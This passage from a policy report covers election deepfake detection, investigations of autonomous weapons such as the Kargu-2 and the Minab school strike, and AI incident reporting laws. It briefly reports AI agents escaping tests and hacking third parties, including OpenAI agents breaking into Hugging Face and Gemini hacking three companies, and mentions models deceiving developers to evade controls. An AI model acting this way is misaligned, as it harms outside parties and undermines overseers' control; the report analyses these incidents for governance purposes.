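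The time such an analysis takes is harder to establish. In *Our Work on AI*, WITNESS promises "timely and in-depth" analysis but doesn't give a typical number of hours. In about a third of cases, its experts had to go beyond AI detection and examine metadata, track related accounts or study the content by eye and ear, which takes time. Health ministries that use the 7-1-7 target record how long each step takes. If WITNESS published these times for its cases, election authorities would know whether they could expect an answer before polling day.

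### Real recordings that people call fake

The Morales recording was one of many genuine files that the force has had to defend. WITNESS (2026) told the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, that about a third of the cases people submit to the force are authentic material that someone has wrongly called AI-generated. Some of these claims come from politicians with something to hide and others from confused viewers.

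In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of one of his own campaign speeches as a deepfake. Several cameras had filmed the event, which had a large crowd and a sign language interpreter. The force's experts confirmed that the video was authentic, but they had difficulty assembling the evidence. Analysts can point to a trace of AI generation when they find one, but finding none shows only that the known traces are missing and doesn't rule out a human impersonator.

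To prove that a recording is real, experts need other evidence, such as footage from a second camera or verified samples of the person's voice. One team made an AI clone of the voice of Marcelo Claure, a Bolivian businessman, to compare it with a leaked call. That was possible because Claure has often spoken in public. For a local candidate or an election clerk, there may be no voice recordings to use for comparison.

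A warning system for deepfakes also has to handle false claims that a real recording is fake, since these can mislead voters as badly as a deepfake can. Warnings may make such claims more believable, because people who keep hearing about deepfakes have a reason to doubt any embarrassing video.

### Signed records and watermarks

Provenance data could help with false denials, because it lets honest people show where their recordings came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. When a camera that supports the standard takes a photograph, it creates a record of the device, the time and any later edits. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check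 that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that the file has not changed since.

The signature doesn't prove that the scene in the picture happened. A person can point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, and the resulting record will be valid. A missing record proves even less, because most genuine files don't have one. Many files also lose their record when they are shared, because platforms create new versions of uploaded files and often drop the attached data. A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't include the original's record.

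A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the picture or sound itself. The generator slightly changes the pixels or audio in a pattern that people can't perceive but software can find, often even after compression. Watermarks helped identify AI-made content after the floods in Nepal in August 2026. Two images on Facebook supposedly showed a town before and after the water came. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, ran them through OpenAI's checking tool, which found SynthID watermarks in both, showing that they were made with OpenAI's tools. A second *Fact Check* by Thompson (2026) examined a video of a fighter jet bombing a dam. Early copies, from May, had an AI watermark, which helped show that the video was fake and older than the flood.

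Watermarks identify only the output of companies that add them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a file is real.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. It also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose any deepfakes they publish, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies both duties from 2 August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed giving tools already on the market more time to meet the marking requirement. Working groups that included WITNESS have been drafting a code of practice on marking and labelling, according to WITNESS's *News and Events*.

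Brazil's election rules require labels on AI content. According to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026), the fact-checking agency Lupa examined 920 posts that used AI during the 2026 campaign, classed 554 of them as deepfakes, and found that most of the posts lacked the label. People who want to deceive voters have the least reason to comply, but labels can still help platforms sort the honest majority of AI content from the rest if companies apply them automatically.

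### Accounts that act together

Analysts who look for coordination compare accounts instead of judging each post. They record what each account posts and when, then link accounts that repeatedly share the same video, text or web address within a short time, such as a minute. A few matches mean little, because thousands of people share popular posts, but a group of accounts that match repeatedly is suspicious. Analysts then look for supporting signs, such as accounts created in the same week or advertisements paid for by the same obscure buyer.

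Looking for coordinated posting works in any language and whether or not the content involves AI. During Hungary's 2026 election, FACT's *CIB Analysis* found comments that repeated the same scripts with a volume and regularity well beyond normal political enthusiasm. The apparent aim was to crowd out real discussion, so individual comments didn't need to be convincing, or even false.

This method also raises false alarms, because genuine supporters who post the same slogan at an agreed hour can look much like a bot network. It is better at showing that accounts are connected than at showing who runs them. Before Malta's election in May 2026, researchers linked a set of new websites and Facebook pages that favoured the governing party and bought advertisements under obscure identities. They could not prove who was responsible, according to *Weekly Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the European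 Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers.

### Reports from fact-checkers, campaigns and voters

People can find evidence that detection software cannot access. A voter can forward a message from a private group, and campaign staff know where their candidate was on the day of an alleged speech. Fact-checkers also ask for help across borders. When a clip of a collapsing dam circulated in the Philippines after the Nepal floods, local fact-checkers asked a specialist unit in India to examine it. VERA Files' *Fact check* describes how the unit ran five detection tools and studied the clip by eye. In the EU, fact-checkers can flag election threats to platforms through the Rapid Response System.

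Before Brazil's October 2026 election, the electoral court and Google launched a YouTube tool that automatically searches for AI videos imitating candidates. Nery (2026), in *TSE e Google lançam ferramenta para mapear deepfakes de candidatos nas eleições*, reports that the tool is supposed to return results within two days. That is useful in August but may be too late for a video that appears the day before the vote.

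Attackers also abuse reporting channels. In Malta, coordinated complaints led Facebook to take down an opposition-owned news outlet's page, which Meta restored only after direct contact. A Russian campaign known as Operation Overload or Matryoshka sends its own fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers, by email and in replies to their posts. The senders appear to want either to get free publicity or to keep the fact-checkers too busy for other work. A rise in reports may therefore be part of the attack.

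### Single deepfakes or their distribution

A monitoring group with few analysts and little time has to choose between checking suspicious recordings one by one and watching how material spreads. The 2026 elections allow a rough test of the two approaches. *Four General Elections, Four Information Battlegrounds* (Cesarini, 2026) compares EDMO's monitoring of Hungary, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Malta in the spring. The German state of Saxony-Anhalt, which voted on 6 September, is a fifth case.

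| Election | Misleading content | Signs of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Large amounts of AI content, mixed with edited real footage | Hundreds of TikTok accounts, all created in March 2026 |
| Bulgaria | Little AI content | Nearly 49,000 Telegram posts across 42 channels |
| Cyprus | Mostly real footage, selectively edited | Five anonymous advertising operations with more than 450 ads |
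| Malta | Mass-produced AI images and videos mocking rivals | Linked websites and pages that appeared shortly before the vote |
| Saxony-Anhalt | Short videos with stolen media logos | A bot network on X |

An AI detector would have found almost nothing in Bulgaria and little in Cyprus. In Hungary it would have found so much that analysts would still have had to decide what mattered, and some of the AI use was openly acknowledged. The governing party, Fidesz, posted a video of a girl mourning a father supposedly killed fighting in Ukraine, with a caption saying that it might be AI. In all five elections, however, researchers found leads in the way material spread.

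Saxony-Anhalt is the clearest example of early warning. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the German research centre CeMAS documented 141 videos between 30 June and 28 August, which CeMAS attributes with high probability to Operation Overload. The videos were about state and local elections in Saxony-Anhalt and three other German states. They used the logos of outlets such as Der Spiegel and Die Zeit, and falsely accused 53 politicians from five parties of addiction or of crimes such as murder and fraud. Analysts could connect the videos because the format, accounts and targets kept recurring. EDMO was already relaying a statement about the campaign from Germany's domestic intelligence service on 24 July, 44 days before the Saxony-Anhalt vote. In early August, journalists reported on briefings from security officials, including in Reuters' *Russia steps up disinformation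 before German elections, security sources say* (2026).

If fact-checkers had treated each video as a separate case, they would have had 141 to debunk, which is roughly what the campaign's organisers seem to want. A single warning about fake videos with media logos also prepared voters for videos that no one had made yet.

No one knows whether the warning reduced the harm. The far-right AfD, which the campaign did not target, won clearly but without an absolute majority, and false claims of election fraud circulated around the vote. Nobody has shown how many votes the videos changed, if any. In Hungary, Fidesz lost despite its AI campaign, which also suggests caution about judging a campaign's effect by its volume.

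Even experts who agree on the pattern can use different names for it. *Russian disinformation targets voting system and candidates in German elections* (Flannery, 2026) gives Storm-1516 as another name for Matryoshka. Cesarini treats them as separate operations, and Meyer says Microsoft calls Matryoshka Storm-1679. Two governments exchanging warnings under these names could easily mistake two campaigns for one.

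Some evidence also supports watching single items. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, researchers found little AI content, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as ordinary political content, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). One leaked recording in the last days of a campaign can spread without a bot network if journalists and real voters share it. EDMO's comparison can't rule this out, because its researchers were looking for coordination and would naturally find more of it.

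On balance, distribution seems the better thing to monitor continuously, because monitoring it gives weeks of notice, works in languages with few speakers and also catches campaigns that use no AI. Forensic experts are scarce and can probably do the most good by examining the few recordings that might decide a close race, above all leaked audio that appears shortly before a vote.

Fact-checkers can partly predict which stories will cross borders. A hoax about the private life of Péter Magyar, who defeated Fidesz, spread in more than a dozen languages within weeks of his taking office and fooled the Polish opposition leader Jarosław Kaczyński. Disputes about Cypriot candidates or Maltese spending pledges did not spread abroad. Cesarini concludes that stories cross borders when they involve an internationally known figure, so fact-checkers who debunk such a story should warn colleagues abroad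 at once.

### What researchers cannot see

Outside researchers can find coordination only in data that platforms let them collect. Meta offers them a search tool, the Content Library, but during the Bulgarian election it covered only pages with at least 15,000 followers and profiles with at least 25,000. EDMO's Bulgarian researchers found 291 election posts from 210 sources with too few followers to be covered. The posts had more than 12 million views, an average of over 41,000 each.

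Follower thresholds, which let researchers search only established accounts, are poorly suited to detecting influence campaigns. These campaigns often rely on new accounts, which have few followers and reach people through advertisements, shares and the platform's recommendations. EDMO's *Orban has been defeated but what comes next* reports that in Hungary, a newly created Facebook profile with a picture of a Russian man spent large sums promoting AI videos against the opposition. Researchers restricted by a follower threshold will tend to notice such a profile only after its videos have reached a large audience.

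Telegram presents almost the opposite problem: researchers had a clear signal but little power to make the platform act on it. It hosted the densest pro-Kremlin network of the four spring elections. Many Telegram channels are public, so researchers could see that the number of Bulgarian posts rose by 75% from February to March. But Telegram falls outside the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.

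## Detecting and investigating autonomous weapons in conflict

After a drone strike, investigators usually have only a crater, some fragments and perhaps a video, whereas people who investigate a deepfake have the file itself.

Whether a drone counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on how a soldier sets it up. Suppose it carries an explosive charge, a camera and a computer that can recognise vehicles. The soldier may watch the video and steer the drone into a truck, or mark a truck on the screen and let the drone follow it even if the radio link fails. With other settings, the soldier chooses only a search area and a type of target, and the drone picks the truck. Only this last kind of attack is autonomous. Survivors would see much the same thing in every case, and the explosion usually destroys the onboard computer. The attacking army holds the settings and logs that would show how the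 drone was used.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who orders the attack. The weapon may be ordinary, such as a cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates. An investigator knows that a person gave the order and has to find out how much that person checked. If an officer approves every suggestion after a two-second glance, the software is in effect choosing the targets, though the weapon still isn't autonomous. A log of when each suggestion appeared and when the officer approved it would show this, and the army holds that log too.

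### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage and chips | Model, maker, type of guidance, sometimes whether the computer could recognise targets | Which mode the operator used |
| Video | Time, place, the weapon's last movements | Whether a person was steering |
| Radio recordings | Whether a control or video link was active | Who chose the target |
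| Satellite images | What stood at the site before and after | Why the attacker chose it |
| Procurement records | Who supplied the weapon and with which features | Whether and how the buyer used them |
| System logs | Mode, candidate targets, approvals, timing | Anything that nobody recorded or that someone deleted |
| Testimony | What witnesses saw and what insiders did | The software's part, unless an insider knows it |

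Outside investigators cannot tell from radio evidence alone whether a drone chose its own target. Some piloted drones are controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable and give off no control signal. Other drones need no radio link because they fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch. A drone can also send video home throughout its flight while its software chooses the target.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of an arms embargo, had to work almost entirely without logs. Its report includes findings from military engineers in Tripoli, who collected fragments after an air strike killed 30 cadets at the city's military academy in January 2020. They identified a Chinese-made, laser-guided missile and concluded that a drone had fired it. The guidance system explains how the missile reached the academy, but it can't be used to identify who decided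 to attack.

The panel learned less from images. When explosions killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir in June 2020, its images of the area clearly showed heavy bombardment, but the resolution was too low to identify the munitions. Crews at Libyan ports also hid their work from satellites. They stopped unloading ships during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites could photograph them in daylight, or worked at night, and they used containers to block the view.

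Shipping records helped the panel trace suppliers, though it had to read them sceptically. One cargo plane's papers listed 27 tonnes of men's suits, belts, hats and boots, which the panel took to be military uniforms. Such records can show that a drone reached a country, but not whether the buyer meant to fly it manually or let it find and attack targets on its own.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The same panel wrote what many people regard as the first official account of an autonomous weapon attacking soldiers. In March 2020, the UN-recognised Government of National Accord in Tripoli began an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition,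 a drone that circles over an area and then explodes on a target. The panel added that these systems had been programmed to attack without needing a data link to the operator.

Readers drew different conclusions from the passage. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots treated it as proof that autonomous weapons had been used in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*. The New York Times was more cautious in *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), and the AI Incident Database, a public register, lists the case with the word "allegedly". The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, a legal commentary from West Point, calls it a "possible use".

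The cautious readings are better. The word "or" means that ordinary remotely piloted aircraft, which the Tripoli forces also had, may have hit the convoys. "Remotely engaged" could even suggest a pilot. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do without a data link, and the panel did not tie it to a particular attack with a date, a place and a victim. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* points out that the report gives no details of any deaths.

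The evidence behind the passage is also thin. For this part of the report, the panel listed confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, its own analysis and social media commentary. For the Kargu-2, it referred readers to an annex containing an infographic about the drone. It cited no log, recovered computer or operator's account of an autonomous attack. The panel was more explicit about its evidence elsewhere. It was more than 80% confident that it had identified another loitering munition, the Israeli-made Harpy, from wreckage photographs.

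The Independent reported that STM, the manufacturer, described the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports STM's denial after the UN report appeared. Companies have reason to exaggerate autonomy when they sell a weapon and to play it down when someone accuses them of a crime, so neither description is strong evidence unless investigators can examine the software. The Turkish government did not give the panel detailed answers to its questions about arms supplies.

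The panel did not need to settle whether a person or a computer picked the targets, the question that made the paragraph famous. Its job was to establish whether anyone had broken the embargo, and sending a Kargu-2 to Libya broke it either way. The panel listed the transfer as a Turkish violation.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

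Investigators could work out fairly quickly who had fired, because Iran has no Tomahawks. President Trump blamed Iran a week later, but by then two American officials had told Reuters that US forces were probably responsible. On 11 March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion and that the coordinates had probably come from outdated intelligence. The military had thought it was hitting a nearby Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*.

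The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the compound by October 2016, and a football pitch the following year. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, says the basic fault was that nobody had adequately updated a military record after the site changed. Some people in the US military apparently knew that the record was wrong. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Wall Street Journal report, describes an analyst's note about the site that was ignored. In July, CNN reported that military intelligence systems had warned users that the target information was out of date, and that users had ignored the warnings. If these reports are right, the Minab strike was partly a failure to act on a good warning, similar to the failures at Services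 Australia but with far worse results.

AI's role is less clear. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. That makes Maven a decision-support system. People ordered the attacks, and a Tomahawk doesn't choose its target when it flies to coordinates someone has given it.

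*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every minute and a half, but the rate doesn't show how long each check took. If 100 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had more than two hours per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. In September, government sources described to Bloomberg a "cascade of preventable failures" that included a rushed target list, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI.

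Maven may have proposed the school as a target, or passed along a bad record that an analyst would have used anyway. It may have played no part in this strike. GZERO Media warns that people now blame AI even when there is no evidence that anyone used it. It also describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's fast, confident output over the judgement of a slower, sceptical human. Both warnings seem fair, and a log of who saw which record, and when, would help investigators decide which applies here.

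The companies have not filled the gap. In March, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that people would look back on the war as the first large operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by technology and AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault in the case of the school, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports. Both statements could be true, but outsiders can't check either.

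Anthropic's position is different because its Claude model was reportedly part of Maven. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* describes Claude's role as a "reasoning engine" for decision support and notes that the company fell out with the US government in February. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). In the Medicare case, OpenAI could search its own records for other victims, but if Amodei's answer is accurate, a company whose model becomes part of a military system may be unable to do the same.

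The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article came out. It opened a more formal inquiry in March and interviewed service members, but delayed a related intelligence review, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post, relaying CNN). In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on pressure from Congress. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the document had been nearly finished for months, and that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to hold it until after the 3 November elections.

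### Who investigates, and how long they take

No standing international body is responsible for determining whether a weapon was autonomous, and none can require an army to hand over its logs, so the work falls to people who have other mandates or no mandate at all. Schemes for reporting AI incidents mostly leave out military uses, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced binding rules.

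The Security Council appoints panels of experts for countries under sanctions, which is why one was in Libya. The UN Human Rights Council sets up fact-finding missions by vote. Its mission on Iran already existed, mainly to investigate the government's violence against protesters, and could also investigate the Minab strike. In September the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, concluding that the school was the intended point of impact and that US forces had acted recklessly. It could reach that finding without knowing what Maven did, because the building was clearly identifiable as a school.

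The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) talks to all sides about how they fight, but mostly in confidence, because armies would otherwise deny it access. It may therefore know things about a strike that it will not publish. Its public teaching material includes *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which examines the Kargu-2 passage.

Open-source investigators work from videos, satellite images and interviews, and don't need any government's consent. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, worked with Sky News to reconstruct the Minab attack building by building. Such investigations depend on people at the scene, whose accounts can conflict. For example, the town's mayor said there were three strikes on the school, while later investigations confirmed two missiles.

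Investigators generally establish who fired a weapon much sooner than why. After the Minab school strike, journalists had identified who was probably responsible after five days and the probable cause after eleven. Forensic Architecture published after 138 days and the UN mission after 198, while the Pentagon had published nothing after 271. The Libya panel reported on the Kargu-2 about eleven months after the offensive began. According to Bloomberg, Pentagon staff knew within hours that US forces had hit the school, so slow detection explains little of the public delay. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) reports that the administration was still silent in July.

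Findings that take months cannot help the people under attack, but a faster, cruder signal occasionally might. The first missiles hit Minab at about 11.22 am. Iranian news outlets began reporting a strike on a school at 1.47 pm, and another strike came at around 2.30 pm. Forensic Architecture argues that US forces had an opportunity to reassess the site after the first reports. A team that checked such reports against satellite images and could put a target on hold would have had a chance to stop the later strike, although it would have had only about 40 minutes, and an army at war has reason to distrust enemy media.

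### Building in evidence beforehand

Since outsiders can't recover a log that nobody kept, some proposals would make armies create and preserve the evidence before anything goes wrong.

The most direct approach is to require logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder. For a drone, the log would need to include the software version, the operating mode, the search area, the objects the software considered and any human approval. For a decision-support system like Maven, it would also need the age of each piece of intelligence, the warnings on the screen and the time the officer spent on the case. These systems run on servers, so keeping the records should be fairly easy. Logging is harder for cheap loitering munitions, because the explosion destroys their memory. They could send the log by radio, but armies want autonomy partly so that weapons still work when an enemy jams the signal, and the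 records from those attacks are the most important and the most likely to be lost.

Governments can also review weapons before using them. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Neither the United States nor Turkey has joined the protocol, though the US military reviews its weapons under its own policy. A review creates a record of what a weapon can do and how its developers tested it, which would have answered some of the questions about the Kargu-2. But governments don't have to publish the result, and a software update can change how a weapon selects targets after lawyers have approved it. In the Minab case, a review of the Tomahawk would probably have found nothing wrong, and a review of Maven would have helped only if someone had asked what happens when the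 data are ten years old.

Proposals for African states in 2026 would add checks when a government buys a weapon. This is a sensible start for countries that import their drones, because a buyer has most leverage before it pays. It could ask the seller to disclose every autonomous mode, supply test results, and guarantee that the buyer's own investigators can read the logs. Even a refusal would be informative. The Libyan case shows the limits of these checks, since the Kargu-2 arrived in breach of an embargo, during a war that the buyer was trying to win. Procurement checks can work for a government that wants to control its own weapons, but they do little about a government that doesn't, or about an armed group that gets its drones from a friendly state.

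### The case for secrecy

Armies have good reasons to keep targeting logs secret. A log that shows how a drone recognises tanks can help an enemy disguise them. It may also reveal how much jamming the drone can withstand, or which intercepted call or informant led to a target. These risks are current in the Iran war, where O'Connor reports that Iranian forces are still attacking the American presence in the region. Officers who might face discipline are also entitled to an inquiry that doesn't expose them to judgment in the press before it reaches a finding.

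These are strong reasons to withhold raw logs, but much weaker reasons to withhold basic conclusions. The Pentagon could say how old the Minab record was, whether Maven had proposed the school as a target and whether a person had checked it, without telling Iran much that it could use. Newspapers have already reported much of this. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses how much about the military's use of AI remains hidden from the public. If Bloomberg is right that advisers tied the report's release to the midterm elections, the reason for that delay was political rather than military.

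Armies could also preserve evidence without publishing it. After each strike, an army could calculate a hash of the log, as some cameras do to authenticate photographs, and deposit only the hash with a neutral body. Nobody could read the log from the hash. If a court, a parliamentary committee or a UN inquiry later obtained the log, its experts could use the hash to check that nobody had edited the log since the deposit. They would still have to trust that the original log was accurate, and the army could still refuse to hand it over. The arrangement would most help an army that had done nothing wrong, which could use the unedited log to show that a person had chosen the target.

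## Reporting AI incidents to governments

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, and California introduced a similar duty in January 2026. Before these rules, AI companies were about as free to withhold information as armies, which no outsider can force to hand over targeting logs. Governments can also consult public databases of AI incidents, but these contain little that wasn't already public.

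### Public databases

Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether to include it. Sean McGregor began work on the database in 2018 because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes, while airlines had become much safer by studying past accidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news stories.

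CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the few independent databases rely mainly on news reports and other public sources. They therefore often list incidents too late to give a warning. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. Database editors who rely on the news could not have listed the hacks before then. A near miss known only inside a company may never be listed.

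McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would add their own records to the database, but in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) he concedes that after eight years this has not happened in the way he wanted. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the details engineers need to prevent a repeat. They compared AI with nine US industries where accidents can kill: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine have reporting systems beyond independent databases. The exception is dams, but that industry's database draws on federal programmes, engineers and private collections, so it contains much that never made the news.

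AI incident databases are still useful for research. The Guardian relied on the AI Incident Database's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale, and the OECD drew on the database's work in its common format for incident reports. But a government needs to hear from the company or the victim to learn of a breach in time to limit the damage.

### What the law requires

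The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which include AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines in days. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it.

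In the United States, the main duties to report AI incidents come from state laws. California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
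| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen model files or loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | Essentially the same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
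| Who receives it | The authority in the member state where the incident occurred | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority if danger is imminent | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Are foreign governments told? | Other EU members can be, through the European Commission | No duty | No duty | No duty |
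| When it applies | 2 August 2026 in the original text, with a delay proposed | Article 55 since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This would indirectly delay Article 73, because the postponed rules include the ones that define which systems are high-risk. Until they take effect, Article 73 would apply to almost nothing. The delay would not cover the duty on general-purpose models.

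All the main deadlines start when the company learns of an incident or establishes that one occurred, so none of them would have made OpenAI look for the Medicare breach sooner. A deadline might have helped once it had looked, because both European texts let a company send an incomplete first report. Signatories of the code must then update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final version within 60 days of resolving it.

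Article 73 comes closest to requiring a cross-border warning. National authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident immediately, and the EU already has a network for alerting its members to dangerous products. The AI Act also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have confidentiality agreements, but doesn't require it. California officials may pass a report to the US federal government. A developer could comply with all these rules without the government of the country where the harm occurred being told about it.

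Most election deepfakes and all autonomous weapons also fall outside these duties. The AI Act counts a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence voters, but an ordinary video generator doesn't become high-risk because someone uses it to fake a video of a candidate. California's definition would rarely apply either, because a fake recording is unlikely to injure anyone. The AI Act doesn't cover military systems.

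Few other places have comparable laws. In November 2025, Wei and Heim found reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI only in China, the EU, California and South Korea. China's rules focus on content. Companies must give users a way to complain and must report "illegal content" to the government. Illinois has since passed a law much like New York's, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027.

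No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has broken out of a test, according to Fischer and Presta. Members of Congress introduced at least two bills on AI incidents in mid-2026. McGregor describes H.R. 9333 as starting with definitions and voluntary reporting. The FRONTIER Act of 23 July would create federal oversight of the most capable models, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

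### The Hugging Face breach as a test

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. People usually want a reporting law for events like this.

California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold, which SB 53 sets high. Theft of a model's files or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The closest provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Escaping from a test to attack a third party might qualify on a generous reading.

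New York's law would probably have made no difference even if it had been in force, because its 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the law's definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, though it is unclear whether it had to. The Act defines a serious incident as one that harms people, property or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches fundamental-rights law. The hack arguably did none of these. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The code, which OpenAI signed, lists such breaches and gives companies five days to report them, so the case that OpenAI had to report the hack seems stronger under the code.

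The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This is a good argument for low reporting thresholds, because European officials had a report they could question, whereas California's reporting duty was never triggered.

OpenAI also published a technical report and let METR, an independent research group, investigate. Both steps were voluntary. Hugging Face already knew someone had broken in, which helps explain why this case became public so much faster than the Medicare breach, where the victim had noticed nothing.

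### GovAI's proposals

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Zaheed Kara points out that reporting laws did not bring the recent incidents to light. The public learned of them from AI companies, hacked companies, independent researchers and government evaluators. Kara thinks current laws don't reliably ensure that companies report such incidents, that independent experts investigate them, or that other developers learn from them.

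Two of Kara's seven recommendations would widen the definition. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as what models do during training, testing and internal use, not just after release. These changes would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. They look like the most important part of the brief, because investigators can't follow up unreported incidents.

Two other recommendations on evidence are that governments specify which data developers must keep and require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it still had records of past runs. A website's staff may be unable to distinguish an agent's visit from anyone else's. If agents carried a label identifying their developer, the staff would at least know whom to call. Like watermarks, though, these labels depend on cooperation, and someone running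 an open-weight model could probably remove them.

The brief also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR's investigation produced useful lessons, but voluntary inquiries have been limited in scope and left important questions open. CSET has proposed a permanent investigation agency. The usual model for such an agency is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot regulate airlines. Wei and Heim think this lack of regulatory power partly explains why companies cooperate with it.

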